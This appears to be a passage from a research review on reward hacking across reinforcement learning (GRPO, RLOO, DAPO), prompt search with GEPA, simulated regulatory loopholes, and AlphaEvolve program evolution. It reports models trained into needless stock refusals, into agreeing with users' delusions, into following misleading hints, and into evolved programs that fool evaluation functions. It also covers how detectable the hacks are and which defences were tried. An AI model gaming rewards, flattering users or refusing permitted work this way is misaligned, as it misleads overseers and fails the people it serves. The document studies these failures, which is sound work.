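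The study compared GRPO, DAPO and RLOO. RLOO sets each response's advantage to its reward minus the average reward of the other responses in the group. A 235-billion-parameter model then judged the trained models' responses to test questions. The hacking rate is the share of responses it labeled as needless refusals, stock refusals, or generic and irrelevant answers. Correct refusals of risky questions didn't count as hacking.

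GRPO's hacking rate stayed between 48% and 53% for models with 2, 4 and 8 billion parameters, and RLOO's stayed between 67% and 68%. DAPO's rate fell from 67.2% at 2 billion parameters to 48.5% at 4 billion and 45.5% at 8 billion, the lowest of the three at that size. Yao and colleagues recommend GRPO when the reward is unreliable, because it was the most consistent. Still, the judge scored 62% to 75% of the GRPO models' responses below the starting model's, depending on model size.

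### Did GRPO resist the hack or learn it more slowly?

Yao and colleagues attribute GRPO's lower rate to the way it standardises rewards within a group, which dilutes extreme ones. Suppose one response in a group of eight gives the exact refusal (5 points) and the other seven give 65-word answers (−6 points each). RLOO gives the refusal an advantage of 11, while GRPO gives it 2.65. If the refusal earned 500 points instead, its advantage would be 506 under RLOO and still 2.65 under GRPO.

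Within a single group, however, the two sets of advantages are proportional, so both algorithms push the policy in the same direction. GRPO takes a smaller step than RLOO when the rewards are far apart and a larger one when they are close together. If half of the group scored −6 and the other half −5.5, the advantages would be ±1 under GRPO and about ±0.29 under RLOO. Standardising therefore slows learning of a hack that earns far more than anything else, but it can speed up learning of one that earns only slightly more.

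The training curves fit this account. At 2 billion parameters, RLOO's reward rose fastest and GRPO's slowest. Yao and colleagues compared the algorithms after the same two passes through the training data, not at equal reward, so GRPO's hacking rate may be lower only because it had learned less from the reward.

The KL penalty couldn't have caused the difference. With β = 0.04, the penalized optimum multiplies the odds of the exact refusal against any other response by at least exp(4/0.04), or about 10⁴³. The optimal policy therefore gives the refusal almost every time, whichever algorithm is used, so any model that still answered questions hadn't reached the optimum.

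Models trained with RLOO may have come close to always refusing. A model that always refused would be wrong only on the harmless questions, so its hacking rate would be roughly the share of harmless questions in the test. RLOO's rate was almost the same at every model size, and DAPO's was at the same level at 2 billion parameters, which would make sense if these models had nearly reached that ceiling.

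DAPO's improvement with size is harder to explain. Yao and colleagues credit its separate upper and lower clipping limits, which they think help larger models keep their responses varied. But they list only one clipping limit for DAPO, 0.2, and they apply the shared KL penalty, which DAPO's developers left out. The result may therefore not carry over to the original recipe.

Changing the reward also made a large difference. In separate GRPO experiments, Yao and colleagues used a milder reward that depended on whether a question was risky but still favored refusing. The 2-billion-parameter model's hacking rate was 42.6% with this reward. It fell to 25.5% when they reduced the bias toward refusing and added credit for words that also appeared in a reference answer. Adding a bonus for mentioning objects in the image raised the rate slightly, to 27.7%, because a response could earn the bonus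 by listing objects without using them.

### Searching over prompts

Prompt optimization improves the instructions a model receives and leaves its weights unchanged. *Prompt Optimization Makes Reward Hacking Legible* (Biddulph and Carroll, 2026) compared one such method, GEPA, with reinforcement learning on the same flawed rewards. GEPA keeps a pool of prompts. In each round it picks one, runs the model with it on ten tasks, and shows the responses and rewards to a second, more capable model, which writes a revised prompt. If the revision earns a higher average reward on those ten tasks, it joins the pool.

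The model that performed the tasks was Qwen3-30B-A3B, and each of the three tasks had a built-in flaw:

- In a multiple-choice test, half of the questions came with a hint pointing to a wrong answer, and the reward went to the hinted answer.
- In conversations about delusional ideas, the reward favored agreeing with users who trusted AI uncritically and correcting those who were sceptical.
- In a word puzzle, users asked the model to criticise its own solution, but the judge that set the reward read the criticism and could mark the solution down for it.

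These are the results for the highest-scoring prompts, with hacking rates covering only the cases where a hack was possible:

| Task | Proxy reward | True reward | Hacking rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice (six kinds of hint) | 0.86–0.90 | 0.38–0.40 | 94–100% |
| Delusional ideas | 0.83 | 0.46 | 92% |
| Word puzzle | 0.63 | 0.24 | 92% |

Prompt search can produce hacking almost as often as a task allows. However, all of these prompts came from runs in which Biddulph and Carroll told the prompt-writing model to include strategies that raised the reward, even if they were hacks. Without that instruction, GEPA still found the hints easily, but only one of nine runs on each of the other two tasks reached a hacking rate above 60%.

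Biddulph and Carroll suggest two reasons. The prompt-writing models (GPT-5.2, Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Opus 4.5) rarely proposed hacks unless asked, probably because of their safety training. GEPA also makes a few large changes where reinforcement learning makes many small ones, so it may explore less well. Asking them for hacks raised the final reward by 0.060 on the multiple-choice test. The gains on the other two tasks were similar in size but could be due to chance. Showing the prompt writer responses from a model trained with reinforcement learning raised the reward on the word puzzle by another 0.177, so reinforcement learning had found something on that task that prompt search had missed.

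On two of the three tasks, no prompt fully matched the reward from reinforcement learning, which ran without a KL penalty and used 20 to 160 times as many model calls. So unaided prompt search had a lower hacking rate but was also a weaker optimizer. Part of the lower rate also came from the safety training of the models that wrote the prompts. ES has no equivalent, because the changes it tries are random noise.

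### Reading and removing a hack

When a prompt causes a model to hack, the prompt often describes the hack in plain English. Biddulph and Carroll used a language model to check whether each prompt described the hack, and whether the written reasoning of models trained with reinforcement learning did. Among models that hacked often, the prompts revealed the hack more reliably than the reasoning did on all three tasks. They compared models with similar hacking rates, so differences in hacking rate don't explain the result.

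The gap was largest on the word puzzle. At one level of hacking, the check caught 93% of hacks from prompts whose writer had been asked for hacks, 32% from prompts written without that request, and 1% from the reasoning of the models trained with reinforcement learning. The 32% comes from a single run. The researchers also chose hacks that need no reasoning, so a model has little need to write them down. They expect a model's reasoning to reveal complicated hacks about as well as a prompt does.

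A developer can also delete the instructions that cause the hacking, which is impossible when the hack is spread across billions of weights. Biddulph and Carroll had a language model delete them, and this reduced hacking and raised the true reward on all three tasks. On the word puzzle, the average hacking rate fell from 47% to 25%, and the true reward rose from 0.39 to 0.49.

That editor was told which hack to look for. When given only a general definition of reward hacking, it did about as well on the other two tasks but barely helped on the word puzzle, where the hacking rate fell only to 43%. It left in instructions such as "Do NOT include critique" because it hadn't been told that users had asked for a critique.

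Deleting the main instruction sometimes left traces that still encouraged the hack. One edited prompt still included an instruction to use words like "Quantum" and "RFID", and the model kept supporting delusions with pseudoscience. A prompt may also leave out a hack that the model performs without being told to. In an early version of the word puzzle, the model rarely criticised itself under any prompt, so the optimized prompts didn't need to mention self-criticism.

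### Loopholes in simulated rules

In these experiments, reinforcement learning had a much larger budget than prompt search. *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society* (Liu, Mou and colleagues, 2026) gave every method the same budget of 60 attempts in each of 72 simulated rule systems. The model read a set of rules and a scoring scheme, then wrote a strategy for earning points. A second model simulated the outcome and calculated the score. In the methods that worked in rounds, a new rule closed each loophole that a strategy had exploited.

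Thirty-two of the systems came from real regulations, with later amendments removed. Another 20 contained invented loopholes, and the last 20 placed those loopholes in fictional worlds. Liu and colleagues measured recall, the share of known fixes for which a method found the matching loophole. A language model did the matching, and its labels agreed with human labels on 93 of 100 pairs.

| Method | Real regulations | Invented loopholes | Fictional worlds |
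|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-n | 53.8% | 44.2% | 60.6% |
| Repeated prompting | 42.8% | 46.5% | 50.9% |
| Evolutionary search | 53.4% | 52.4% | 59.5% |
| Reinforcement learning | 61.3% | 52.0% | 52.1% |

Reinforcement learning found the most loopholes in the real regulations but not in the other two sets. In the fictional worlds it came well behind best-of-n, which sampled all 60 strategies from the untrained model without feedback. Repeated prompting is the clearest comparison for measuring the effect of training, because it also showed the model the new rules after each round but never changed the weights. Reinforcement learning beat it by 18 points on the real regulations, 5 on the invented loopholes and 1 in the fictional worlds.

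The evolutionary method adapts EvoPrompt to evolve strategies instead of prompts. A language model combined two high-scoring strategies and altered the result, and the program kept the highest-scoring ones. The evolved strategies were less specific and less feasible than those from reinforcement learning.

Recall measures how many different loopholes a method finds over a whole run, so a method that found one loophole and used it every time would have low recall. These results therefore show how broadly each method searches, but not which method produces the model that hacks most.

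### Which training-time defences did they try?

Liu and colleagues tested four ways of restraining reinforcement learning, on three of the real regulations. Average recall was 0.70 without any defence.

| Defence | Settings | Average recall |
|---|---|---|
| Sampling temperature (normally 1.0) | 0.3, 0.5, 0.7, 1.5 | 0.57, 0.67, 0.70, 0.80 |
| KL penalty, β | 0.001, 0.01, 0.05, 0.1, 0.5 | 0.67, 0.67, 0.73, 0.67, 0.73 |
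| Entropy regularization | 0.001, 0.01, 0.1 | 0.63, 0.73, 0.67 |
| Resetting the trained adapter | every 3 steps | 0.67 |

The best result came from lowering the temperature, which narrows the search by making the model's responses less varied. Average recall fell from 0.70 to 0.57, but even this may be noise. Recall in each system is measured in steps of 0.1, so one loophole changes the average by 0.03, and the drop is a difference of four loopholes out of about 30. Every result for the KL penalty is within one loophole of the undefended run.

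The KL penalty's lack of visible effect is unsurprising. Best-of-n sampling from the untrained model found more than half of the loopholes in the real regulations, so the reference model already proposed many of them, and a KL penalty does little against hacks the reference model already produces. Training also lasted only ten updates per system, which gave the policy little time to drift. The experiment is therefore a poor test of whether a penalty can stop a hack that the reference model almost never produces.

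Changing the scoring didn't help much either. Liu and colleagues multiplied the deduction for bad outcomes in each strategy's score by values from 0 to 20. Larger deductions delayed the first successful loophole, but overall recall stayed about the same.

### Evolution's own record of hacking

Searching with a population is not enough to prevent reward hacking, which also occurs in evolutionary computation. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects 32 first-hand accounts, chosen from 90 submissions, by researchers whose evolving programs and simulated creatures had surprised them.

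Two of the four categories used by Lehman and colleagues are familiar forms of reward hacking. One covers badly specified fitness functions, the scores that evolution maximises, where a high score didn't reflect what the researcher intended. The other covers bugs in software or hardware that evolution found and exploited. They compare the results to stories in which a genie grants a wish literally. The collection shows that such cases arose in many laboratories, but not how common they were, because Lehman and colleagues asked for surprising stories and published the best ones.

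More recent evidence comes from AlphaEvolve, a Google DeepMind system that evolves computer programs. A user supplies a problem description, a starting program and an evaluation function that the system can't modify. Language models then propose changes to the code, and the system scores each new program and builds on promising ones. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (Bäuerle, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) studied 11 mathematicians who ran more than 2,300 experiments with AlphaEvolve over three months.

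Bäuerle and colleagues describe reward hacking as a frequent failure in AlphaEvolve experiments. One evolved program defined a new type of list and changed what its "length" meant. Others returned an unexpected type of data that made the evaluation function give an undeserved high score. An automated reviewer checked for known kinds of exploit before each experiment and caught many of them, but new ones still appeared during the search. Users often ran a short experiment, looked for cheating, corrected the evaluation function and started again. Bäuerle and colleagues don't report how many experiments involved hacks, and they didn't compare AlphaEvolve with reinforcement learning.

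### Why program search lacks the protection of averaging

AlphaEvolve and ES both generate and score many candidates, but ES discards every perturbed model after one update. A hack therefore persists only if models near the new parameters also score well.

A program search can keep a hacked program unchanged and build on it. An exploit can survive even if changing a single character would break it, because the search scores the program itself and not an average over its neighbours. Long runs also make rare exploits likely to appear. If one proposed program in 1,000 contains a hack, a run of 10,000 programs will almost certainly produce at least one, and AlphaEvolve can generate several times that many.

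Random parameter noise is unlikely to produce a working multi-step exploit unless the model is already close to one. But a language model can write such an exploit in a single edit, because it can read code and may know how evaluation functions tend to fail.

Best-of-n and GEPA also select whole candidates by their scores. GEPA averages each prompt's reward over several tasks, which filters out tricks that work on only one of them, but it doesn't test whether small changes to the prompt would destroy the reward. So neither method gets any protection that ES may get from averaging over nearby parameters.
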